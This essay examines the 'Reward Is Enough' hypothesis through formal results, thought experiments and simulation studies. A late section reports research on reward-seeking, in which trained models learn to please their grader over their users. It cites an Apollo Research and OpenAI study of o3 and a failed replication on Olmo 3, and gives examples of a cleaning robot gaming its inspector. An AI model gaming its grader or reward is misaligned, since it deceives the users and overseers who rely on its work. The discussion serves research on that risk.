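The environment then gives a reward of 1 each time the agent does what the policy α prescribes, so an agent that follows α receives 1 at every step. The reward is never more than 1, so no other policy can have a higher return, and α is optimal.

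With a discount factor of 0.9, the faithful agent's return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while an agent that disobeys only at the first step gets 9. If the objective is instead the average reward per step over an endless life, one lapse makes no difference, so α is still optimal but is not the only optimal policy. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same property of averages in its example of policies that differ only in actions taken at most once, which a discounted reward can rank but an average reward cannot.

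A squirrel that buries every nut it finds and never digs one up will starve, yet it perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for each nut it buries and 0 for each nut it eats. The interpretive claim, that one can understand intelligent behaviour as reward maximisation, is just as true of this squirrel as of a sensible one.

The argument extends to policies that choose at random among several actions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that any such policy is optimal under a reward of 0 for each action it might take and −1 for every other action. Their rewards depend only on the current state and action, and they credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with an earlier version that used the whole history.

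An even simpler reward is a constant 0. Every policy then has the highest possible return, 0, so a squirrel that lies still is as optimal as one that forages. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial. This example also rules out the broadest version of the necessity claim, that maximising any reward at all would require intelligence.

### Text prediction as reward maximisation

The same freedom makes it possible to redescribe rival methods as reward maximisation. For example, a language model is trained to give a higher probability to the word that comes next in a passage. One can call the passage its observation, the probabilities it gives to all possible next words its action, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word its reward.

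Suppose that after "the squirrel buried the", the next word is "nut" 80 per cent of the time and "acorn" 20 per cent of the time. The expected reward is 0.8 times the logarithm of the probability given to "nut", plus 0.2 times the logarithm of the probability given to "acorn".

| Probability given to "nut" | Probability given to "acorn" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
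| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.93 |

Suppose a language model's reward is the log probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. Its expected reward is highest when its probabilities match the true frequencies, so maximising this reward and learning to predict text are the same task. On the loosest reading of the hypothesis, every advance in text prediction would then count as a success for reward, and the success of language models could not be evidence against the hypothesis.

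Silver and colleagues, however, treat prediction as a rival objective, so they need some reason to separate it from reward maximisation. Their objection to mathematical optimisation supplies one. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions change what it observes next, whereas a language model's guess in training has no effect on which passage it receives next. This distinction is sensible, but their formal definition of an environment also allows cases where the agent's actions have no effect on later observations. Excluding text prediction would require adding the condition that they do.

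### Choosing the reward first

Silver and colleagues anticipated the made-to-measure reward. They conceded the point and rested their case on the stronger claim about ordinary rewards. The two versions differ in the order of the choices:

- **Loose version:** for every behaviour, there is some reward that the behaviour maximises.
- **Strong version:** for many ordinary rewards, any behaviour that maximises the reward in a rich environment will exhibit the abilities of intelligence.

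In the loose version of the claim, one observes a behaviour and then finds a reward that fits it. In the strong version, one specifies the reward and environment first, then predicts behaviour that may not appear. The copying proof establishes the loose version but is irrelevant to the strong one.

The paper also claims some robustness to the choice of reward, and not only in its pebble example. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain, would also need to perceive, move about and handle objects. So would a kitchen robot that maximised a healthy-eating index or positive feedback from its user. This could be tested by keeping the environment fixed, varying the reward, and seeing whether similar abilities develop. If small changes in reward produced wholly different abilities, or none, the strong version would be hard to defend.

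"Reward Is Enough" states that behaviour maximising cleanliness must yield all the abilities on its list. Glukhov's counterexample is a robot that maximises cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Such a robot would need to see and move, but not to converse or gently persuade children to be tidy. The paper's authors might reply that a human inspector who supplies the reward would be unlikely to give good marks for smashing crockery. The outcome would then depend on the inspector's judgement, and so on who chooses the reward. The two sides are arguing about what a stated reward requires, which they could not do if the claim were empty.

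The words "rich" and "many" are still vague. When an agent earns plenty of reward without learning to talk, a defender can always say that its environment was not rich enough. If "rich" means "such that success requires intelligence", the description of the environment makes the claim circular again. "Reward Is Enough" sometimes comes close to this. It says that if an environment needs social intelligence, reward maximisation will produce it, which is true of any ability needed to maximise reward.

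Course slides from McGill, Doina Precup's university, offer a more concrete standard. They describe the natural world as rich enough and most environments used in reinforcement-learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". But the natural world is only one example. A fair test would require experimenters to settle on a measure of richness before training began. Experiments that vary the environment, described in the next section, can partly supply one.

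### Rewards that cannot see the past

Limiting which rewards are allowed also gives the claim content. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether every task has a suitable reward of this type. Precup and Satinder Singh, two of the four people who wrote "Reward is enough", also worked on this paper.

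Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, by choosing his rewards. Alice may state her task as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of possible sequences of events. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* give an example of the last kind: reach the goal in five steps, or else within ten, or else don't bother. Alice succeeds if Bob's expected returns match her preferences. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

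A two-state case shows why. Bob turns left or right at one junction, then left or right at a second, which he reaches whichever way he turned at the first. Alice will accept "left then right" and "right then left", but not two turns in the same direction. Let a and b be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and c and d the rewards for turning left and right at the second, after any discounting.

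| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | a + d |
| Right, then left | Yes | b + c |
| Left, then left | No | a + c |
| Right, then right | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both of the others. If "left then right" and "right then left" are both optimal, left and right must be equally good at both junctions, which makes "left then left" optimal as well. Bob then has no reason to avoid "left then left", whatever rewards Alice chooses.

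The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on the past. Alice can then give Bob a reward of 1 at the second junction when he turns the opposite way from his first turn. Alternatively, she can keep a Markov reward and include Bob's first turn in the description of his current state. Bowling and colleagues note that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves this counterexample.

The two-junction case isn't unusual. No Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid either, if the state records only Bob's position. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the proportion that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also devised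 an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a precisely stated task, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so for such tasks a computer can test whether reward can express them.

Their reasons for restricting themselves to Markov rewards are also relevant to the 2021 paper. Biologists and economists usually think of reward as the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the entire history are also hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. An unrestricted reward can express Alice's task, but also any scripted behaviour.

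The theorem only partly answers the charge of triviality. As Skalse and colleagues showed, a Markov reward can still make any single policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. The theorem's restriction matters only when Alice wants to allow several policies and exclude others, or to rank them. Abel and colleagues were also testing the older reward hypothesis, which concerns goals. They suggest that future work should ask whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior", which is the question "Reward is enough" raises.

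### A framework rather than a hypothesis?

A defender can grant that the loose version is unfalsifiable and reply that it was never meant to be a prediction. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions of intelligence, including reward optimisation, using an idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, they should ask whether the new concept is close enough to the old one, exact, simple and fruitful, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. Zoologists made this kind of replacement when they narrowed the meaning of "fish" to exclude whales. On this view, Sutton's "almost by definition" is harmless, provided that nobody presents the definition as a discovery. Chen himself prefers a different definition, based on predicting the future and benefiting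 from the predictions.

Sutton's appeal to David Marr's first level of explanation, which covers what a system computes and why, supports the same defence. The statement that a cash register adds up prices belongs to this level, and it is useful because it makes sense of the buttons, the gears and the receipt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly defends the reward hypothesis as an idea that was meant to organise thinking about goals and went on to seed the whole research programme. The McGill slides that call *Reward Is Enough* a thought experiment describe its question in similar terms, as whether one could view the pursuit of reward as a single, overarching formulation of the problem.

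A framework like this is useful when it suggests hypotheses that can be proved wrong. Sutton gave one in the AIhub interview. He said that dopamine signals a change in the brain's prediction of future reward, rather than the reward itself, which is why a scientist feels good on hearing that a grant has come through, before spending any of it. If he is right, a fully expected reward should cause no extra burst of dopamine when it arrives. Experimenters can test this, and finding such a burst would refute the hypothesis about dopamine without refuting the general idea that brains maximise reward.

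Evolutionary psychologists have had the same argument with their critics for decades. Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would object less to explaining traits as adaptations if any such explanation could ever lead to "its rejection for want of evidence". Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues defend their field in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (2026) by separating four levels, with natural selection at the top, followed by theories of particular areas of life, specific hypotheses and concrete predictions. They adopt the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that researchers may protect the top level from refutation as long as the lower levels keep producing new findings.

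One of their examples is Robert Trivers's theory that the sex which invests more in its offspring will be choosier about mates. The theory predicts that males should be the choosier sex in species where they invest more, and biologists found this in Mormon crickets, red phalaropes and some pipefish and seahorses. Costello and colleagues also list hypotheses that their field has tested and given up, including the idea that male homosexuality evolved because gay men helped their relatives to raise children.

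The comparison only partly helps defenders of "Reward is enough". In evolutionary theory, the quantity being maximised is fixed. Biologists know to count offspring, or copies of genes, before they look at any particular trait. The 2021 hypothesis leaves the reward open, so it resembles evolutionary psychology only after somebody has specified the reward. Defending the hypothesis as a framework also cannot protect the learning claim, which is a forecast and has to be tested against evidence.

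### What would count against each claim

Costello and colleagues propose a useful way to check any hypothesis, which is to suppose that one of its predictions fails and ask whether the hypothesis could still be true. The answer differs among the three claims.

The interpretive claim passes only with a reward that someone has named in advance. Without one, it survives every failed prediction.

A single good counterexample would refute the necessity claim, but the test is hard to carry out because nobody knows the highest possible reward in an environment as complex as a forest or a city, so nobody can confirm that an agent has reached it. A practical substitute is to compare agents. If an agent without language consistently earned at least as much reward as the best agents with language, in an environment that both sides had agreed was rich, language would not be necessary there.

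The learning claim has the opposite problem. Silver and colleagues specify neither the algorithm nor the amount of experience. A single success would confirm the claim, but failure with today's algorithms cannot refute it, because a future algorithm might succeed. For failure to be informative, defenders of the claim would have to say which learners count as powerful and how much experience should be enough.

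| Claim | What it forbids | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive: one can understand intelligence as serving reward | Nothing, if any reward will do. With a reward named in advance, it forbids abilities that contribute nothing to that reward | An ability that researchers can remove without reducing the named reward |
| Necessity: maximising reward in a rich environment requires the abilities of intelligence | An agent that earns the most reward possible in such an environment but lacks one of the abilities | An agent without the ability that matches or beats the best agents with it, in an environment judged rich beforehand |
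| Learning: powerful learners in rich environments will in practice become intelligent | Powerful learners that remain narrow despite ample experience of a rich environment | Repeated failure by learners that met an agreed standard of power, within an agreed amount of experience |

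## Does a rich environment force an agent to become intelligent?

The necessity claim rests on a short inference:

1. In this environment, no agent can earn the most reward possible without ability X.
2. This agent earns the most reward possible.
3. Therefore this agent has ability X.

The argument is valid, but both its premises are hard to establish outside a simple game. Showing that an ability is needed requires ruling out every way of earning the maximum reward without it, and no real agent in a forest or a kitchen earns quite the maximum.

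### How close to the maximum is close enough?

The value of an ability is the difference between the highest return any agent could earn and the highest return an agent without the ability could earn. An agent that falls short of the maximum by less than this difference must have the ability, but one that falls short by more may or may not have it.

Suppose a squirrel could recover at most 100 nuts in a winter. The best squirrel with no memory for places would recover 60, and the best squirrel that never bluffed its rivals would recover 97. A squirrel that recovers 90 must then have a memory for places, but it need not be able to bluff. So for real agents, which rarely earn the maximum reward, the argument gives good reason to expect abilities that add a lot of reward but little reason to expect those that add only a little. For example, a kitchen robot that washes every dish promptly might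 lose almost no reward by ignoring what people say.

The figure of 60 has to be the most that any squirrel without a memory could recover, including clever ones nobody has imagined. One such squirrel might bury all its nuts under oak trees and later dig under every oak it meets. If this trick recovered 95 nuts, memory would add only 5, and the squirrel with 90 nuts might have no memory. The examples in "Reward Is Enough" do not rule out such substitutes for memory.

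The 2021 paper defines an agent as having limited machinery, and these limits weaken its argument when abilities compete for room. If a squirrel's small brain can hold either a good memory worth 30 nuts or a talent for reading rivals worth 25, the best squirrel with that brain has the memory and lacks the talent, even though both would bring more food.

The same limits also rule out a counterexample. An agent with unlimited storage could carry a table of the best action for every possible history. It would earn the maximum reward by looking up actions, without planning or understanding anything. *Physics of RL*, an essay about how reinforcement learning shapes a model's reasoning, describes a similar extreme, in which a model memorises good actions for each of its training environments. A forest is too varied for any finite brain to hold such a table, so a squirrel needs a more compact way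 of choosing actions.

### Counting pebbles

The boldest example in the 2021 paper is an agent that receives a reward of +1 for each pebble it collects. The example leaves out details that determine whether the agent would need to invent technology or found a company.

Suppose the agent controls one robot arm that can lift 100 pebbles a day, and each night the tide leaves 1,000 pebbles within the arm's reach. The agent is rewarded only for pebbles the arm lifts, and it cannot rebuild the arm. It can therefore be rewarded for at most 100 pebbles a day, and it can reach that limit by picking up the nearest ones. Quarries, tools and companies would not increase its reward, however complicated the rest of the world is.

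Now suppose the arm can lift more. Travelling to other beaches would give the agent access to 5,000 more pebbles a day, and quarrying would supply another 20,000.

| Arm's daily limit | Scooping only | Scooping and travel | Scooping, travel and quarrying | What the maximum requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Scooping |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Scooping |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Travel |
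| 50,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 26,000 | Travel and quarrying |

The planet and the reward are the same in every row, and only the arm changes. With an arm limited to 6,100 pebbles a day, an agent could earn 6,000 by travel alone, over 98 per cent of the maximum, without discovering that stone can be quarried.

Time matters too. Suppose the arm can lift 50,000 pebbles a day, but the agent must spend 30 days building the quarry and collects nothing in that time. It gives up 6,000 pebbles a day for a month in order to collect 26,000 a day afterwards. With a daily discount factor γ, building pays only if

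γ³⁰ × 26,000 > 6,000

which requires γ to be above about 0.952. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would do better to keep visiting beaches.

A defender can reply that these restrictions are artificial. If pebbles gathered by human helpers also count, or if the agent can earn money and buy a larger arm, the limit of 100 disappears, and persuasion and engineering become worth learning. Silver and colleagues evidently have this freer agent in mind, because they include persuading people among its methods. Their example is plausible for an agent with an unlimited reward, a long horizon and many ways to extend its reach, but much less plausible if any of these is missing.

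### Bacteria and mammals

Evolution raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* treats natural selection as scientific support for the 2021 hypothesis. It argues that, with survival as the ultimate reward, mutation and selection were enough to produce all life from bacteria to mammals, and eventually the cortex, which lets mammals learn from their surroundings and live in groups. The article also notes that evolution created both intelligent and non-intelligent life, but concludes from this only that the steps that led to humans would be hard to repeat.

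The remark also counts against the necessity claim. Bacteria live on the same complicated planet as people and have been under pressure to reproduce for far longer. They reproduce extremely well without brains, language or plans. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after one day if food and space allowed. The pressure to reproduce can therefore lead to intelligence, as it did in mammals, but it doesn't have to.

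The best reply uses the paper's definition of an environment, which includes the agent's body. A bacterium can detect some chemicals and swim towards or away from them, but it cannot see a predator coming, pick up a stone or hear a warning. By this definition, its environment is much poorer than a monkey's, although both live on Earth. A defender can add that natural selection keeps organisms that reproduce at least as well as their rivals, which need not be the best possible organisms.

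This reply saves the claim by narrowing it. How rich an environment is now depends on what a particular agent, with its senses, limbs and lifespan, could gain from a further ability. It cannot be judged by looking at the planet alone, or at the beach in the pebble example.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

Simulation lets researchers change the environment while keeping the agent's body and reward the same. Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, including David Silver, did this in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They trained a two-legged walker that could move only in a vertical plane, a four-legged creature and a humanoid on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and uneven ground. The reward was mainly for moving forward quickly, with small additional terms such as a penalty for effort and, for the humanoid, a bonus for staying upright.

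The simulated bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn as the course required, although the researchers did not specifically reward any of these movements. Bodies trained on hurdles generally coped better with unfamiliar conditions, such as a change in friction or slope, than bodies trained on flat ground. The bodies learned faster when the hurdles started low and got higher along the course.

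The result illustrates the necessity claim quite directly. Jumping gains an agent nothing on flat ground, but when the agent meets a hurdle it cannot walk around, it must jump to get any of the reward beyond. However, the range of movements that agents learned was no broader than the range of obstacles, which the researchers had chosen.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, replaced fixed obstacles with opponents that were also learning. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents received no reward for touching the objects.

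The teams went through six stages:

- The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
- After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place.
- After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.
- About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps out of the way and lock them down.
- After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" on it to the shelter.
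- The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

In this experiment, each team's new skill gave the other team a reason to learn another. A ramp is useless to a seeker until the hiders build a shelter. Other learners can therefore make a simple physical world richer. Surfing, one of the most surprising skills, was possible only because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it, which real physics does not allow.

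Baker and colleagues also tested how much the stages depended on variety. In the main experiment, the room layout and the numbers of players and objects changed from game to game. When the researchers removed some of this variation, fewer of the skills emerged. One likely reason is that variety makes the skills easier to discover. To benefit from a ramp, a seeker must bring it to a wall, climb it and drop into the shelter, and it is more likely to stumble on this sequence if some games begin with a ramp in a convenient place. The narrow version of the game also rewards using a ramp, but the agents may never discover how. Variety can therefore help an agent learn an ability without making the ability more necessary.

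The researchers then gave the trained agents five new tasks that tested skills such as remembering where objects were and building from a plan. On three of the five, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and finished with a higher reward than agents that trained from scratch or had first trained by seeking out novelty. They had no such advantage on the other two, so their skills only partly carried over.

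DeepMind created much more variety in XLand, a system that automatically generates three-dimensional worlds and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which described XLand, appeared about two months after "Reward Is Enough". Each agent in the last generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 different worlds, for a total of 200 billion steps. A typical goal was to be near an object of a certain colour, or to keep an opponent away from one, and an agent earned reward while its goal was met.

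The final agents earned at least some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a human player. They also made progress at games that the team had written by hand and kept out of training, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. However, an agent could earn some reward just by trying things until something worked. The agents also learned much less when the system did not filter out training tasks that were too easy or too hard for their current level.

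XLand is only indirect evidence for the 2021 hypothesis, because each agent received a description of its goal and the goal changed from game to game. This design resembles the collections of environments that Silver and colleagues wanted to replace with one environment and one reward.

These experiments are several years old, and much of the work has since moved to language models trained on large collections of tasks. In 2026, developers still had to supply variety piece by piece. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, describe current training as a "brute-force paradigm" that gathers ever more environments and ever longer tasks. They attribute this largely to a weakness of Transformers, the neural networks behind today's leading language models, which are still poor at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Unless that improves,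 they expect each new area to need its own training data.

Their remedy is a harness, which is software that divides a task into parts and calls the model on each. If all the parts resemble things the model has seen in training, it can handle a whole task that it has never seen. This matters for the necessity claim because an agent can earn high reward in a thousand environments by learning a separate skill for each. It needs a general ability to combine those skills only when it meets problems that they do not cover separately.

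### A theorem about agents with many goals

An experiment can show that an ability appeared, but not that it had to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that general agents must have one ability, knowledge of how their environment works. They were responding to an old dispute in AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge when an agent interacts directly with its surroundings, without any internal representation of them.

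Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state completely and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state doesn't change over time. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching a state eventually or at the next step, instead of a fixed reward, and chooses its actions accordingly. Goals can be chained into a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and can offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, its chance must be at least 90 per cent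 of the best possible.

The proof works out what an agent must know from the choices it makes. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70 per cent of the time. The robot's goal is either to press the red button and then see the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or to press the blue button and then see it open more than six times. The chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so a competent robot presses blue. If the number in the goal is seven instead of six, the chance of at most seven openings is about 62 per cent, so the robot should press red. Switching at seven shows that the robot acts as though the door opens about seven times in ten.

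By asking such questions about every action in every state, one can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's behaviour. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the reconstruction contains errors. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

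| Depth of goals, n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Longer goals require more accurate knowledge, even from an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate. Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1 per cent of the time, even an optimal agent with goals of depth 101 could be wrong about its probability by 1.4 percentage points, so it might behave as though the event never happened. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence they had assumed.

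They also found that an agent needs this knowledge only when its goals extend beyond the next step. An agent may be perfect at goals that concern only the next step, and its behaviour will still reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment, although its behaviour yields a less accurate model. The proof requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent need only be competent at far fewer goals than the original definition covers.

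The theorem is strong evidence that an agent of this type must have one kind of ability, but the phrase "world model" can suggest more than the theorem establishes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults a separate internal model when it plans, or that it has language or social intelligence.

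### From many goals to one reward

The theorem concerns agents that are already competent at many goals, but the agent in the 2021 paper has only one reward. Silver and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because one long and varied life contains a vast number of subgoals. Whether this argument holds depends on how varied the agent's choices are.

Suppose a squirrel chooses every day between two trees. The first has nuts 90 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, and both offer the same number when they have any. The best policy is always to visit the first tree, and this would still be true if the first tree had nuts only 60 per cent of the time. The squirrel can therefore maximise its reward by knowing which tree is better, without knowing either probability.

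Suppose instead that the squirrel can either take one nut for certain or visit a tree that has nuts 40 per cent of the time. If the tree offers two nuts, the expected gain is 0.8 and the squirrel should take the certain nut. If it offers three, the expected gain is 1.2 and the squirrel should visit the tree. A squirrel that gets both choices right is acting as though the chance of finding nuts lies between a third and a half. More choices with different numbers of nuts would narrow the range.

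A life full of changing trade-offs can therefore force an agent with a single reward to learn about its environment, as a long list of goals does in the theorem. This supports the paper's reply, but the agent has to learn only the facts that affect its choices, and only as precisely as those choices require.

Neither version explains how an agent becomes competent. Richens and colleagues start from an agent that succeeds and work out what it must know. The learning claim is about whether learning from reward produces such an agent.

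### When variety favours unwanted strategies

A varied environment may also favour strategies that nobody wanted, even though the abilities "Reward Is Enough" lists are ones a designer would usually welcome. Language models now train on many tasks scored by a grader, usually a program or another model. Since all these tasks have a grader, working out what it will reward could help a model on every one of them.

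*Physics of RL* examines this possibility with a simplified mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the trained system either reasons about how the task will be graded, which the essay calls reward-seeking, or uses a skill specific to the task. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common. Each approach improves with practice, and some of that improvement carries over to other tasks.

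A strategy that improves slowly in any one environment can overtake faster ones if it also improves from practice in the others. Suppose that a round of practice improves a local skill by 3 points in its own environment and by nothing elsewhere, but improves reward-seeking by 1 point in that environment and by 0.1 in each of the others. If the agent practises one round in each of 5 environments, reward-seeking gains 1.4 points in each, less than the local skill. With 21 environments it gains 3 points, the same as the local skill, and with 30 it gains 3.9.

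In the essay's model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start of training. This requires that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The essay describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and recommends testing them on small models. A reader's comment adds that arithmetic probably also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety would favour it too.

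Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They use it to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and have tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

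This prediction and the necessity claim rest on similar reasoning. If a rich environment selects for whatever repeatedly brings reward, it selects for perception and planning, and it may equally select for skill at pleasing whoever gives the reward. The kitchen robot might learn to clean well, or to skip the cupboards its human inspector never opens.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement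 learning on answers that a computer can check.

Neither study isolates the effect of variety, because each compares earlier and later stages of training. *Physics of RL* outlines a more direct test, which trains the same model on single environments and then on larger groups of them to see whether reward-seeking takes over more easily as the groups grow.

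## Who chooses the reward?

"Reward Is Enough" (2021) assumes that the agent already has a reward. Engineers write the rewards for machines, and evolution supplied the rewards of animals. The agent doesn't choose its reward by maximising reward in either case, because an agent without a reward has no basis for preferring one choice to another. A critic can therefore accept all of the paper's conclusions about abilities and still object that it leaves out the choice of reward, which determines what those abilities are for.

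Maximising a further goal can explain why a reward was chosen, but that goal then needs an explanation of its own. Suppose an engineer rewards a kitchen robot for cleanliness because her employer wants to please customers. The reward follows from the employer's goal, but one can still ask where that goal came from. If a program instead tries out many rewards and keeps the one that pleases customers most, it is maximising customer satisfaction, and somebody had to choose that goal.

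Specialists in reinforcement learning have long known that their theory works the same way whatever the source of the rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) consider this a strength, because the same mathematics covers hunger, an engineer's task and the effects of addictive drugs. They also consider it a weakness, because it postpones the question in their title. Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward Is Enough".

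A defender can reply that every explanation takes something as given. An astronomer who predicts a planet's orbit from its present position and speed has explained something, even if she cannot say how the planet got there. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that follow from a reward, so where the reward comes from may be a separate question. This reply works if most rewards lead to much the same abilities. If only a few carefully chosen rewards lead to those abilities, the choice accounts for much of the result, and leaving it out is a serious gap.

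### Ability, and what an agent uses it for

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little for producing general intelligence. In their view, people want to adjust the reward because they assume that only a carefully constructed one could produce it. They argue that the natural world is so complex that an agent would need many abilities even to maximise a reward for collecting pebbles. They suggest that the capacity to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal that it is given", meaning that the two can vary independently.

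This reply conflates the question of which rewards will make an agent capable with the question of which will make it use its capabilities for things people want. An engineer needs to answer both. If the reply is right about capability, the second question becomes more pressing. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might be as capable as one rewarded for running a hospital, so an agent's capability would be no evidence that its designers chose a good reward.

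Ben Dickson points out in TechTalks that the kitchen robot could make the kitchen cleaner by removing every piece of food, but the people who use the kitchen would probably be unhappy about it. Suppose a day's cooking produces ten dirty items, the robot has time to wash nine, and its reward is −1 for each dirty item left at night. If the family cooks, the robot gets −1. If the robot throws out the food and nobody can cook, it gets 0.

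The engineer could add a reward of 5 for each meal people eat in the kitchen. With three meals a day the robot would get 15 − 1 = 14, so it would keep the food. But the engineer would then have to decide how many dirty plates a meal is worth, and the robot would have a new reason to discourage the family from eating out.

The example does not count against the claim about ability, because the robot that empties the cupboards still has to see, grasp and plan. It may need to plan well if the family keeps buying food.

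Dickson suggests some remedies, including a hierarchy of goals, built-in knowledge and human feedback, but he thinks using them would be cheating on the reward-only approach. This is too strict about feedback. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow people to supply the reward, for example with a thumbs-up, answers to a survey or a remark in ordinary language. They say such feedback can express a vague goal that a person recognises only on seeing it. A human inspector would presumably mark down empty cupboards as well as smashed crockery, though the agent would then be relying partly on the inspector's judgement.

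Feedback also gives the agent a reason to please whoever scores it, and the scorer may not want the same thing as the people the agent serves. The study of OpenAI's o3 model by Højmark and colleagues, described in the previous section, found that this tendency grew with more training on reward, in a run that included no safety training. Researchers did not find the same effect in Olmo 3, which suggests that it may depend on how developers train a model.

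### Searching for the best reward

Singh and his collaborators designed an experiment to study where rewards come from. They described the method in 2009 and developed it in a longer article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), which "Reward Is Enough" cites.

Their method separates reward from fitness. Fitness is a score for a whole life and stands in for reproductive success. Reward is the signal from which the agent learns while it is alive. An outer search looks for a good reward, and within it each agent searches for good behaviour:

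1. The researchers choose a candidate reward from a large set.
2. They draw an environment at random from a family of similar ones, such as rooms with food in different corners.
3. A new agent lives out its life there, learning from the candidate reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. They calculate the fitness of that life.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 in many environments and average the results.
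6. They do the same for every candidate and keep the reward with the highest average fitness.

In symbols, the best reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life spent learning from the reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The search runs over all the candidate values of r.

Some candidate reward functions give one reward whenever fitness increases and a lower one at all other times. Singh and colleagues call these fitness-based rewards. The best candidate can't do worse than these, since they are among the candidates, and the experiments tested whether it could do better.

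The first experiment, in the 2009 paper, used a grid of 36 squares with four rooms connected by gaps in the walls. One corner had food and another had water. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after drinking it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

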